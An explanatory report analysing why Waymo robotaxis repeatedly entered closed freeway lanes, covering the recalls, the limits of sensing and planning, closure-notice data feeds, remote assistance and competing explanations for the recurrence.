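The second recall followed a collision. Claims Journal reported that a Waymo car followed the hand signals of a police officer directing traffic at an intersection until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers described the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Together, the accounts suggest that the car stopped when the officer told it to, lost sight of the officer and then drove on. Neither account says where or when the collision happened, what the car hit or whether anyone was hurt.

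If that is what happened, the car's mistake is easy to understand. At most intersections a traffic light stays in view, so the car can keep checking it. An officer may raise a hand once, turn to face the other traffic and disappear behind a passing bus, and drivers are still supposed to wait. An ADS has to store the instruction and follow it until the officer gives a new one. If the software drops the instruction once the officer is out of sight, the car may go back to following the traffic light, which may well be green.

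Waymo finished updating its software for this problem on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall with NHTSA. A software update would settle only this recall, but Hogan wrote about the two filings as if they were a single recall with that remedy.

The update for manual traffic control and the one meant to reduce exposure to closed lanes have the same date. They may have been part of the same software release, though Waymo hasn't confirmed this. By Potter's dating, the car on Interstate 280 also tried to pass the Highway Patrol that day. Neither recall clearly covers what that car did. One covers closed lanes and the other covers people directing traffic at intersections, whereas a traffic break involves police cars moving along an open freeway. Waymo could correct both defects as it described them and still have a car that tries to drive around a traffic break.

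### The state of service at the end of November

On 30 November, Rivers reported that the closed-lane recall still had no fix and that Waymo was keeping its robotaxis off freeways until it was confident they could handle closed lanes. Riders in the five areas that used to have freeway trips could still take a Waymo, but only on local roads and, as Hogan put it, "minor state highways". Long trips that would mostly have used freeways now take longer.

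Waymo had no remedy by 30 November, but the delay was not unusual. It had been 19 days since California's restriction and 13 since the reports of the nationwide pause. In the spring, Waymo took four weeks after its second restriction on freeway driving to begin installing new software. That software did not keep the cars out of closed lanes, so it would be reasonable for Waymo to take longer this time. Neither the company nor the DMV has given a date for the cars' return.

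## Why are temporary lane closures hard for an automated driver?

A person who sees a slanting row of cones and a flashing arrow understands at once that the lane is ending. An ADS must detect the cones and signs, work out that together they close a lane, weigh that against a stored map in which the lane is open, predict what the traffic around it will do, and choose a path. At 65 mph it has only seconds to complete these steps, and a mistake in any of them can put the car in the closed lane.

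### How Waymo's software is built

Waymo has described its software only in outline. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), two components process the scene. One combines data from all the car's sensors over time and reacts quickly. The other is a vision-language model (VLM), a type of AI that handles both images and text. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini to interpret rare and complicated situations. Both feed a third component, which predicts how other road users will behave, produces a detailed map of the road and generates paths for the car. A separate validation layer checks those paths. The full models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them.

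In an example from Waymo, the lanes around a burning vehicle may be physically clear, but the car should still turn around or take another route, and the VLM can signal it to do so. An empty lane behind a row of cones poses much the same problem because nothing physically prevents the car from using it, but the cones are much less conspicuous than a burning vehicle.

### Detecting cones and signs at a distance

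Waymo's cars use three kinds of sensor. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar measures the shape of the scene with laser pulses, cameras read signs and colours, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust.

A cone is a small target at freeway distances. The height of an object in a camera image, in pixels, is

h = fH / Z

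where H is the object's real height, Z its distance and f the camera's focal length in pixels. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, a study of how automated cars can choose a path through a construction zone, used a focal length of 2,059 pixels for their road videos. With that camera, a 28-inch cone is about 12 pixels high at 120 metres, roughly the distance a car needs to stop from 65 mph. At 1,000 feet it is 5 pixels high. Waymo's cameras may well be sharper, and its lidar helps, but any sensor gets less detail from a cone the further away it is.

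A detector's training also affects how many cones it misses. For *ROADWork Dataset* (2024), Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University collected 7,416 images from 18 US cities and labelled 15 kinds of object found in construction zones, including cones, barriers, arrow boards and workers. They then measured detectors by average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more objects and falls as it raises more false alarms. Two off-the-shelf detectors designed to find any object a user names scored 2.9 and 4.2. A standard detector trained on ROADWork scored about 30.

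Even the trained detector scored only 16 on small objects, compared with 44 on large ones. This matters on a freeway, where a car has to react to cones while they are still far away and look small. Newer off-the-shelf detectors would probably do better than those of 2024, and Waymo trains its software on its own driving data.

Signs were hard to read for the same reason. A text-reading program got 56% of the words right across all the signs in ROADWork but only 13% on signs that covered less than 32 by 32 pixels. Enlarging the small signs first raised their score to about 35%. With the camera described above, a diamond-shaped sign with four-foot sides stays below that size until the car is about 110 metres away, which leaves just under four seconds to read it. That is enough if the view is clear, because the last warning sign stands well before the taper, but a truck in the next lane can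 easily hide a sign for four seconds.

Nearly all of ROADWork's images show daytime scenes in good weather. Crews often close freeway lanes at night, so a detector's scores on these images may overstate how well it finds cones in the dark.

### Recognising that a lane is closed

A car can detect every cone and still not recognise a closure. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a cone in a parking lot doesn't indicate a construction zone. When they searched other collections of driving images for construction zones, they counted an image if it contained at least three relevant objects, of at least two kinds, that together covered at least a tenth of the picture.

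The rule worked well for searching. In one large collection, the detector trained on ROADWork found 411 images, and 85% of them showed construction zones. One of the off-the-shelf detectors found only 32, and 52% of those showed construction zones. But the rule would be a poor guide for a car on a freeway, because a taper made only of cones contains one kind of object, and distant cones cover far less than a tenth of the picture.

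Liu and colleagues sorted their test scenes with a rule that comes closer to describing a taper. The rule requires at least four cones or similar devices on one side of the road, in a line that slants across the car's direction of travel. On a freeway the slant is less than one degree. From far away, a taper looks much like a row of cones along the shoulder that don't close a lane, and a bend in the road could hide the slant.

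An automated car also has to keep track of what it has already detected. A human driver remembers an arrow board from half a mile back and knows that the lane is still closed. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) notes that most existing systems look for construction zones one video frame at a time and generally don't distinguish between approaching a zone, entering it, driving through it and leaving it. At 65 mph, a car beside a closed lane with cones 100 feet apart passes about one cone per second. Software that judges each frame separately might find strong evidence of a closure in one frame and very little in the next, once the car has passed the nearest cone.

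### A map that shows the lane open

Waymo's cars carry a detailed map, which Waymo calls a "prior" and treats as an input alongside the sensors. The map helps in poor visibility and lets the car use more of its computing power on what is new, such as a sudden detour or a temporary stop sign. Waymo updates it continuously, but a crew can close a lane between updates.

In probability theory, a prior is an estimate made before looking at the evidence, and new evidence changes it by multiplication:

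odds after the evidence = odds before × how much likelier the evidence is if the lane is closed

Suppose that one stretch of lane in 1,000 is closed at any given time. The car sees a few distant cones, a sight 200 times more likely if the lane is closed than if it is open. The odds of a closure rise from about 0.001 to about 0.2, a probability of 17%. If the car then sees a flashing arrow board, which is 50 times more likely with a closure than without one, the probability rises to 91%. If a truck hides the arrow board, the probability stays at 17%.

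These numbers are invented, but they show what can go wrong when a system gives its map too much weight. If the prior probability of a closure were 1 in 100,000, the same cones and arrow board would raise it to only 9%. Old lane markings can make this worse. They usually match the map, so software that treats them as separate evidence for an open lane counts the same information twice.

Trusting the map too little causes the opposite problem. A car might then slow down on an open freeway because of a few stray cones on the shoulder. An official closure notice could help with both errors, since the car could assign a higher probability of closure to the affected lane before arriving.

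### Predicting the traffic

Other vehicles can reveal a closure before the cones are visible. If every car ahead leaves the right-hand lane within a few hundred feet, the lane is probably ending. Software that predicts each vehicle separately may treat these movements as ordinary lane changes and the empty lane as open. A work truck driving inside the closure can also mislead the software, because it looks like traffic using an open lane.

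The car also needs good predictions to merge. Drivers leave a closing lane at different points, some at the last moment. If the software wrongly predicts that a driver will give way, the car may run out of lane before it finds a gap. If the car is already in the open lane, wrongly predicting that someone is about to cut in can make the software overestimate the danger of that lane.

### Choosing a path

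Many planners generate several possible paths, give each one a penalty score and follow the path with the lowest score. The example below is an illustration, not Waymo's code. A car is travelling in the open lane beside a row of cones when a truck on its other side starts to drift towards the car. For each of three paths, the planner adds up the risk of hitting other traffic, a penalty for braking or swerving, and a penalty for entering a closed lane. The closed-lane penalty is 10 multiplied by the probability that the lane is closed. The car has detected some cones but no arrow board, so it estimates that probability at 17%.

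| Path | Risk from traffic | Braking or swerving | Closed-lane penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed in the open lane | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Brake hard in the open lane | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Move between the cones | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 × 10 = 1.7 | 2.7 |

The gap between the cones has the lowest penalty, so the car drives through it. If the car had also seen the arrow board, the penalty for the gap would have been 9.1 and it would have braked in its own lane.

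More generally, let P be the probability that the lane is closed and K the penalty for entering a closed lane. The expected penalty is 1 + PK for moving between the cones and 4 for braking, so the car enters the lane whenever PK is less than 3. If K is 10, the car stays out only when P is at least 30%. If K is 2, it enters even when P is 100%. The car can therefore wrongly enter a closed lane because it underestimates P or because K is set too low. These errors match the two causes Waymo gave for the spring incursions, a failure to recognise the construction zone and the wrong priority between hazards.

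The size of the other hazard matters too. If the truck were closer and the penalty for braking were 12 instead of 4, the car would enter whenever PK was less than 11. With K at 10, it would always enter. The car can see the truck directly, so it counts that danger almost in full, but it has to infer the closure, so it discounts the danger there. A planner like this tends to underrate the danger to workers who are still out of sight beyond the cones.

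The same calculation can keep the car in the closed lane. Suppose merging back into dense traffic carries a penalty of 3.5, and the car still puts the probability of a closure at 17%. The expected penalty for continuing is then only 1.7, so the car stays in the lane. With nothing in front of it, it has little reason to slow down. This would explain why a car might speed up after driving through the cones, as Slade said his did.

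Liu and colleagues found that choosing the path was a large part of the problem in real construction zones too. Their software generated 120 possible paths for each of 2,306 recorded scenes and compared them with the path a human driver had taken. In 87% of the scenes, at least one path was within an average of 10 pixels of the human's. But software that ranked the paths by their geometry and the positions of nearby cones and barriers often chose a worse one. The best available path was off by 6 pixels on average and the chosen one by nearly 13, so poor selection caused 53% of the error. The study did not test Waymo's planner.

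Waymo says a machine-learning model generates its cars' paths, and that it trains this model partly with rewards and penalties in simulation. It also prefers to let data, rather than people's assumptions, determine what matters. In a system like that, the weight on staying out of a closed lane is spread across the whole model and depends on what the training covered, so there may be no single penalty that an engineer can look up and raise. Waymo told NHTSA that its June remedy gave construction zones more appropriate priority. This could have meant new rewards, new training examples or an explicit rule.

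Waymo says its validation layer, a separate AI-based system, checks every proposed path against the laws of physics and of the road, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Yet the cars drove into closed lanes. One possible reason is that the path looked safe because an empty lane contains nothing to hit. The layer could still have rejected the path as illegal, but only if it had registered the lane as closed.

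The validation layer may also not be fully independent of the model it checks. Waymo wrote in December 2025 that the model that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them, along with the objects and road layout that make validation possible. If that model wrongly represents a closed lane as open, the validation layer may well approve a path into it. Waymo has not said what the layer did during the incursions.

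### Using vision-language models

A VLM can describe a construction zone correctly and still plan a bad path through it, even though it can read signs and has learned from text and images what cones are for. *WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well general-purpose VLMs plan paths through ROADWork scenes without extra training. The models detected cones and barriers but tended to base their reasoning on more familiar things, such as traffic lights and pedestrians. The paths hit an obstacle in 17% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, though newer models have since replaced both.

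The team then trained a much smaller model in steps. Training it only to copy human paths brought the collision rate down to about 15%. Training it also to explain each decision and name the manoeuvre before drawing the path brought the rate to 11%, but the path matched the named manoeuvre only 80% of the time. In the last step, the team rewarded the model for making the two agree. Agreement rose to 100%, and the collision rate fell to 7%, which still means about one path in 14 hit something.

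Liu and colleagues found a similar gap. Their VLM agreed with a human description 93% of the time about which side of the road the construction zone was on, but 2.25% of the paths it drew would have ended on the side to avoid. The team therefore used the VLM only to help choose among paths that other software had drawn and to check the result, which cut the figure to 0.69%.

The benefit was clearest in the 137 most dangerous scenes, where a car that carried on as before would have hit something, entered the work area or run into the line of cones. The combined system made one of these errors in 24% of those scenes, compared with 34% without the VLM, so it was still far from reliable enough to keep a car out of a closed lane.

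VLMs are also slow. Liu and colleagues' model, running on a single workstation processor, took 0.7 seconds to interpret a scene and about 3 seconds to complete its output. A car at 65 mph travels 21 metres in the first interval and 90 in the second. Waymo acknowledges that VLMs respond too slowly to control a car and, by themselves, estimate positions and distances too poorly, so its cars use faster software to steer. A VLM could still be useful half a mile before a closure, when there is time to read the signs and plan a merge, but it is much less useful when a truck drifts towards the car and the planner has a fraction of a second to reject the gap between the cones.

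### What the research tests leave out

Studies based on ROADWork mostly test whether software can recognise objects or draw a path through a scene, neither of which is quite the task Waymo's cars failed at. The recorded paths that Liu and colleagues used have no timestamps, so their results don't account for speed or reaction time. A path that a car could follow safely at 25 mph but not at 65 gets the same score for both speeds.

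The usual measures can also miss the mistake Waymo's cars made in May. Jiang and colleagues counted a collision when a path crossed an obstacle, but a car can drive through a 100-foot gap between cones without touching anything. Liu and colleagues used stricter checks, including one for paths that cross a line of cones. That check marks a small area around each cone, so a path through a wide gap may avoid every marked area. They also checked whether the path ended on the closed side, but this only works if the VLM has named that side correctly.

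Waymo researchers released 4,021 driving segments of rare situations in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Each segment is 20 seconds long and is meant for testing models that turn camera images directly into a path. To show how rare such situations are, the researchers searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs. An automated search picked out 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving 0.03%, or roughly 300 miles in every million.

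Construction is one of the dataset's 11 categories. The paper's text doesn't give construction's share, but intersections, debris and pedestrians are the three largest categories, so construction makes up at most a quarter. The category includes road closures that change the car's route, people in uniform directing traffic, and damaged road surfaces. An ordinary freeway lane closure doesn't clearly fit any of these, because the car can stay on its route by changing lanes. Freeway scenes are most prominent in a different category, vehicles cutting in.

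To evaluate models, Xu and colleagues asked trained raters to score three possible five-second paths for each scene from 0 to 10. Raters deducted two points for a safety or legal violation or a late reaction, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A model whose path stays close to a rated path receives that path's score. At freeway speed, close means within 1 metre sideways after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five. Beyond that, the score falls steeply, but never below 4.

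This scoring method is a sensible way to compare models, since there is often more than one good way to drive, but it is less useful for measuring rare and dangerous errors. If a model that usually scored 8 drove into a closed lane in one scene out of 100 and scored 4 there, its average would fall by only 0.04. The models the paper discusses in detail scored between 7.54 and 7.99, so a model that entered closed lanes could still rank near the top.

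The test is also "open-loop", meaning the recorded scene doesn't respond to the path the model proposes. It therefore can't show whether a car that had entered a closed lane would slow down, stop or continue towards the crew. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say realistic simulation would have required too much computing power.

Waymo runs internal simulations in which the traffic reacts to the car. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a system that generates artificial camera and lidar data for events as rare as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. Freeway lane closures are far more common, and Waymo could presumably simulate thousands of them at 65 mph with different cone layouts and nearby hazards. It has not published results from any such tests.

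## Can closure notices and remote staff keep the cars out?

The simplest protection is to learn of closures in advance and route the cars around them. This should have been possible in Phoenix in April, since the closures there were planned. Waymo told NHTSA that its cars had not recognised the ramp closure signs, but that doesn't explain why they were heading for those ramps in the first place.

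Waymo may not have collected the closure notices. It may have collected them but failed to mark the ramps as closed, which is an easy mistake if a notice gives only the closed stretch of freeway and not the ramps that lead into it. Or a notice may have had the wrong time or place. Waymo has not said which happened. Its June remedy changed how it handled planned closures, which suggests it had been missing some.

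### From the road crew to the car

A contractor who wants to close a freeway lane first asks the state's transport department for permission, giving the place, the lanes and the hours. Caltrans handles these requests through its Lane Closure System, where crews also report when they have set up, removed or cancelled a closure. In Arizona, ADOT publishes its planned closures, as it did for the weekend of 17 to 20 April. A company like Waymo must then collect the notices, match each one to the right lanes and ramps on its own map, and reroute its cars. A mistake or delay at any step can leave a car heading for a closed lane.

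Matching is harder when every agency describes closures in its own way, so the US Department of Transportation (USDOT) started the Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx), a common format for publishing them. Adoption is voluntary, according to USDOT's *WZDx v1.1 Common Core Data Specification Reference Document*. The latest version, 4.2, dates from February 2023, and two engineering bodies, ITE and SAE, are turning the format into a formal standard, according to USDOT's *Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx)*.

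The table lists the main fields, based on *Work Zone Documentation* from OHGO, Ohio's traffic information service, and *Schema Structure* from Rekor, a company that sells traffic data.

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Start and end times | Date and time in UTC, so 22:00 in Phoenix appears as 05:00 the next day |
| Times verified | Whether a person or a roadside device has confirmed that work has started or ended |
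| Positions verified | Whether a GPS device measured where the construction zone starts and ends |
| Location method | Whether the agency places the ends of the zone by its cones, its signs or the nearest junctions |
| Vehicle impact | Which kind of closure it is, such as all lanes closed, or some closed with a merge to the left |
| Type of work | Whether the construction zone stays put or moves along the road |

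One agency could place the start of a closure at the first warning sign and another at the taper, nearly a mile further on, so a car needs the location method as well as the location.

Rekor marks the GPS checks as optional, so an agency can follow the format and still publish only what the contractor planned. Since version 4.0, WZDx has also had a second feed for equipment on the road, which *Creating a WZDx Feed* says covers each device's location, status and live data. This feed could show that a crew has switched on an arrow board fitted with a transmitter, which is much better evidence of a closure than a permit issued the week before.

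It is hard to tell how many agencies publish live data. FHWA's *Work Zone Mobility and Safety Program* lists WZDx feeds from only five agencies: the transport departments of Texas, Iowa, Massachusetts, North Carolina and Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out Ohio, and doesn't separate live feeds from planned schedules. Neither Caltrans nor ADOT is on it, although they run the freeways where Waymo's cars had the most trouble. Both publish closures in other ways, so Waymo could have used their notices but would have had to convert them itself.

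Good figures on how often closures start late, move or never happen are also scarce. Open Data Network's *Maricopa County Regional Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx) v1.1 Feed Sample*, an early version of the county's feed with data from 2019, includes a planned end time, a verified end time and a percentage for the agency's confidence in the timing of each construction zone. Its example planned end times fall a few minutes or seconds before midnight, while the verified ones are all at 4 p.m. These examples may come from different construction zones, so comparing them doesn't give an error rate. But they look like rounded or default values, and a car could not rely on them to the minute.

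### A closure that starts early

Suppose a state lists a freeway closure for 22:00, but the crew finishes setting up at 21:30. If a Waymo car passes this spot every five minutes and the company reroutes only cars due at 22:00 or later, six cars will reach the cones between 21:30 and 21:55 with a map that shows the road open.

A live feed would shorten the gap. Suppose the arrow board reports at 21:30, the state's feed takes five minutes to pass the report on, and the company takes one more to update its routes. A car must also receive the update before it passes the last exit, which is two miles, or nearly two minutes, before the cones. The gap is then about eight minutes, and only the cars that reach the cones at 21:30 and 21:35 fall within it.

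The expected number of incursions is

N = c × g × m

where c is the number of cars per minute, g the gap in minutes and m the share of cars that fail to recognise the closure. If m is 5%, the half-hour gap gives 0.2 × 30 × 0.05 = 0.3 incursions each time this happens, and the live feed cuts that to 0.08. These averages hide an important risk, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake. The fleet could pass 19 early closures without trouble and send all six cars into the twentieth.

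The company could also allow for errors by treating the road as closed from 21:00. On a night when the crew starts on time, 12 cars would then take a slower road unnecessarily, which is a small inconvenience. It could also keep the road off its routes until someone verifies that the work has finished, regardless of the planned end time. This works well when a ramp or a whole freeway is closed, because the car needs another route anyway. It is more disruptive when a crew closes only one lane, as in the Bay Area in May. Such closures are so common at night that a company avoiding all of them might have little freeway service left.

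A notice can still help the car recognise those closures from what its sensors detect. In the earlier example, where one lane in 1,000 was closed, a few distant cones raised the probability of a closure to only 17%. If a notice had already raised that probability to 50%, the same cones would raise it to 99.5%. The notice doesn't need to be exact, as long as the car raises its estimate well before the listed time.

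Some closures will never appear in a notice. The Highway Patrol can start a traffic break as soon as someone reports debris, as it did on Interstate 280 in November, and officers may close a lane with flares after a crash. A company has to rely on its cars and staff to detect these closures on the road.

### Warning the rest of the fleet

Once one car encounters an unexpected closure, the company can mark the lane as closed on every car's map, route the other cars onto another road, or bar its cars from that stretch of freeway until someone confirms it has reopened. Marking the lane keeps freeway trips running but relies on each car to merge correctly. The other two options work even if the software can't recognise cones.

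Several cars entered closed lanes on the same day in April, May and November, so a quick warning might have prevented many of the incursions. How quick it had to be depends on how far apart the cars were, which Waymo has not disclosed. The table shows how many of seven cars, the number in the Bay Area on 18 May, would enter a closed lane if none of them recognised it. The delay in the table is the time from the first incursion until the warning changes the other cars' behaviour.

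| Time between cars | 1-minute delay | 12-minute delay | 1-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 minutes | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 25 minutes | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A staff member with a phone and a map could have kept most of the cars out if they were 25 minutes apart, but with only 40 seconds between them, only an automatic warning would have been fast enough.

Waymo can change its whole fleet's maps within a day. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car encountered a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, according to the company's flood recall report to NHTSA. Waymo made interim changes, updating its maps and tightening its limits on driving in bad weather. All the affected cars had these changes by the end of that day, according to the date in NHTSA's recall letter. New driving software takes much longer, and the June remedy for construction zones took two weeks to reach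 every car. But a day is too slow for a closure that lasts one night, and Waymo has not published how quickly it can send a warning about a single lane.

Someone or something also has to notice the first incursion. A car that mistakes a closed lane for open freeway won't report the closure, so an automatic warning system works best when most cars recognise a closure and a few miss it. If the layout confuses all of them, the company has to find out from a passenger, the police or its own checks. In September 2025, Waymo found through "field monitoring" that one of its cars had driven on before a school bus pulled in its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Such monitoring helps Waymo correct its software, but it would protect the next car at a construction zone only if it worked within minutes.

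A warning also covers only one place. After the first Phoenix incursion on 11 April, Waymo could have barred its cars from that ramp for the rest of the closure, but this would not have helped at a different ramp eight days later.

### Remote assistance at freeway speed

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff help driverless vehicles. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gave an unusual road closure as an example of when its staff are useful. But Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a truck must stay safe even if nobody answers, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described a similar division of work in his reply to Markey. A Waymo car can reject the advice it requests. Waymo's staff don't watch the cars continuously, and McNamara wrote that their job does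 not include helping cars avoid collisions in real time.

Remote staff are limited in what they can do before a car enters a closed lane. If the car mistakes the lane for an open one, it won't request help, and nobody is watching to catch the error. This probably happened in Phoenix, where the cars did not recognise the closure signs.

When a car does request help from a remote agent, the answer arrives in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the agent takes to look and reply. At 65 mph, a car travels 291 metres in ten seconds, farther than the length of the whole taper. A car that requests help at the first cone may therefore pass the end of the taper before the answer arrives.

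Senator Edward J. Markey's office was more concerned about the delay in the connection. Its report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, criticises Waymo for using staff in the Philippines, where the typical one-way delay is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for its US centres. At 65 mph, a car travels about three metres in the extra time each way. That could matter if the staff were steering, but they are not. At a lane closure, nearly all of the distance a car travels before it gets a reply comes from the time a person needs to understand the scene and respond.

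Remote staff could still help before an incursion, but the car would have to ask as soon as it detected something that didn't match its map, without waiting until it was stuck. The car is 54 seconds from the taper at the first warning sign and 28 seconds from it at half a mile out. Either would usually be enough time for an agent to look at the signs and confirm which lane is closing. McNamara wrote that Waymo's cars sometimes ask for more context even when they could confidently proceed, and that they usually resolve the question themselves before anyone answers.

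If cars asked for help at every possible closure, a small team would have more work. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If that number of agents had stayed the same, each would have covered 64 of the 4,488 cars Waymo had by November, though the company may have hired more. We can't work out how long cars might wait at busy times, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles receive help.

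Remote agents can also give wrong advice. Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. The car could have rejected the advice but followed it. An agent who mistook a closed lane for an open one might do similar harm, especially if the car had been right to hesitate.

Remote assistance is more useful once a car has entered a closed lane and detected the error, provided that it slows down or stops. While the car is stopped, an agent can take half a minute to study its camera feeds. Waymo's US-based team of senior agents, who talk to riders and the police, could ask officers at the scene whether the car should stay or leave, and by which route. This is probably why Waymo's June changes expanded remote assistance for cars that had already entered a construction zone.

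Waymo also has a tool for moving a car that has stopped in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, with its wheels at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February, nobody had used the tool outside training. The tool might help clear a stopped car out of a work truck's way, but if people were on foot nearby, the agent would need someone at the scene to confirm that the path was clear.

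## Did one defect return, or were there several?

California's DMV called the autumn incursions "recurring", while Waymo filed a separate recall and spoke of "unusual circumstances". Both descriptions could be accurate, because the DMV was describing where the cars went and Waymo was describing how they got there. The table lists what each has disclosed.

| | Phoenix, 11 and 19 April | Bay Area, 18 May | 1 October to 6 November | 9 November |
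|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 6 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Type of closure | Planned construction zones with closed ramps | Freeway lane closed with cones | Closed freeway lanes, including an active construction zone on Route 101 | Freeway lanes closed for construction and marked with cones |
| How the cars got in | Past ramp closure signs | Between the cones, from the next lane | Not published | Not published |
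| Cause Waymo gave | Failure to recognise the signs | Failure to recognise the zone, wrong priority between hazards, or both | "Improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes | Same recall, same wording |
| What Waymo did next | Operational changes to improve awareness of closures | June remedy: recognition, priorities, lower speed, planned closures | Software update to reduce exposure | Stopped freeway driving; remedy still in development |

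The closures of 9 November look most like the one in May, since both involved cones and construction. But nobody outside Waymo knows how the cars got in. If they drove straight through the taper, they failed to recognise that their lane was ending. If they moved over from the next lane, they might have been avoiding another vehicle. If they joined from a ramp inside the closure, the fault was probably in the route or the map.

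Waymo's descriptions of the two defects overlap too, but the November description, as Claims Journal reported it, omits speed. That may be because the June remedy had slowed the cars, though a press statement is weak evidence for that. The November description also covers any closed freeway lane, including one closed by police after a crash.

### What the counts allow

Whether the rate of incursions rose or fell between spring and autumn depends on when each count starts. The rate fell by about a fifth, from 0.34 a day (13 in 38 days) to 0.28 (11 in 40), if each period starts with its first incursion on Waymo's list. That method leaves out the quiet months before each first incursion. The rate rose from one incursion every 14 days to one every 12 if the spring count starts with the launch of public freeway rides and the autumn count with the cars' return in June.

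Neither figure allows for how many closures the cars passed. Let E be that number in each period. The share of closures that a car entered is then 13 / E in the spring and 11 / E in the autumn, and the autumn share divided by the spring share is

0.85 × (E in spring / E in autumn)

The share of closures that led to an incursion fell by 58% if the cars passed twice as many closures in the autumn, but rose by 69% if they passed half as many. The 24 incursions are therefore consistent with a remedy that prevented most failures or with one that prevented none.

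The cars may have passed more closures in the autumn, because the fleet had grown and public freeway service had spread from three areas at its launch to the five that Aguilar Prieto listed in November. But riders had to apply for freeway trips after July, and Waymo had changed how it handled planned closures. If the June remedy sent more cars around closures, it reduced the number they passed, and a rate per closure passed would not reflect that benefit. A fair comparison would therefore need freeway miles as well as closures passed, and Waymo has published neither for these periods.

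The incursions also came in groups. All 13 in the spring happened on three days. The 11 in the autumn happened on at least four, assuming that incursions occurred on the first and last dates of the range Waymo gave for the first eight. The autumn looks slightly better than the spring if we count cars, but slightly worse if we count days. Days may be the better measure, because an engineer would learn little more from seven cars misreading one set of cones than from one car doing so.

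### Did the June remedy fall short?

The simplest explanation is that the June remedy did not correct the defect. Most of the autumn closures that anyone has described were ordinary construction zones, which the June software was supposed to recognise better and give more weight. Waymo's wording in November, as in June, also suggested that the software had failed to recognise them.

Waymo told NHTSA in July only that its new software would "improve" recognition, so the update could have helped without eliminating the defect. If the old software missed one closure in 1,000 and the new software missed one in 5,000, some cars in a large enough fleet would still drive into closed areas because of the same defect.

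Waymo has listed no incursions for the 98 days between its return to the freeways and 1 October, but this is weak evidence that the remedy worked. Waymo also listed none for the 150 days of public freeway rides before the first Phoenix incursion, though it later estimated that all its freeway-capable systems had the defect throughout that period.

### Were the autumn closures different?

The June remedy may instead have dealt with the closures Waymo knew about, and the autumn closures may have had features its engineers hadn't seen. Something similar had already happened in the spring, between Phoenix and the Bay Area.

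Waymo's reference to "unusual circumstances" fits this explanation, and so does the traffic break on Interstate 280, which had no cones, signs or closure notice. But that break accounts for at most one of the 11 incursions. Waymo hasn't described anything unusual about the other closures, such as a missing arrow board or a truck that hid the taper, though it could do so in a sentence if there were such a feature.

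The separate recall is little evidence of whether the same defect returned. If the autumn incursions involved sixth-generation systems, as Wilkins wrote, Waymo would probably have had to file a new report for them even if the defect was identical.

### Did a later change bring the problem back?

A software release can bring out a problem that earlier versions didn't have, as Waymo documented when it recalled 3,067 systems in December 2025. After slowing or stopping for a school bus, its cars sometimes drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo had long designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. According to its report to NHTSA, this caused no problem around school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software then sometimes calculated that the car was blocking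 the school bus it had stopped for, or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and the first known violation followed on 22 September.

The same thing could happen at a lane closure. In the earlier planning example, the total penalty for moving between the cones was 1 + PK, where P is the probability that the lane is closed and K is the penalty for entering a closed lane. Suppose the June remedy tripled K to 30. With P at 17%, moving between the cones then has a total penalty of 6.1 and braking has a total penalty of 4, so the car brakes. Now suppose a later release predicts more danger from the truck drifting towards the car. If that raises the total penalty for braking to 8, and for holding speed to more than 8, the car goes through the cones again, even though K is still 30.

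A release that reached the fleet in September 2026 would fit the timing, since the listed incursions began on 1 October. But Waymo hasn't disclosed what it released that autumn or which version each of the 11 cars was running. The spring defect may have had a different history. Waymo named the releases that started and ended its school bus problem, but in the June recall for construction zones it included every freeway-capable system produced since March 2022 and named no release. It apparently hadn't traced that defect to a recent change.

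Wider service increases the number of closures the cars pass, and so the expected number of incursions, but it can't bring back a defect that the June remedy had removed. It could expose the cars to unfamiliar layouts in a new city, but that wouldn't explain Burlingame, because Waymo had been carrying riders on Bay Area freeways since 2025 and had already had seven incursions there.

### How Waymo could find out

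Waymo could tell these explanations apart by replaying the recorded scenes in simulation with different versions of its software. The table shows what each explanation predicts. "October software" means whatever version the cars were running when the autumn incursions began.

| Replay | June remedy fell short | Autumn closures were different | Later release caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June software in the May scenes | May still enter | Stays out | Stays out |
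| June software in the autumn scenes | Enters | Enters | Stays out |
| October software in the May scenes | May still enter | Stays out | May enter |

The middle row is the most useful. If the June software stays out of the lanes that the cars entered in the autumn, something changed after June. If it enters them, the June software already had the weakness, and the May scenes would show whether Waymo had corrected anything. Waymo may well have run such tests, since it needs the answer to design a remedy, but it has not published any.

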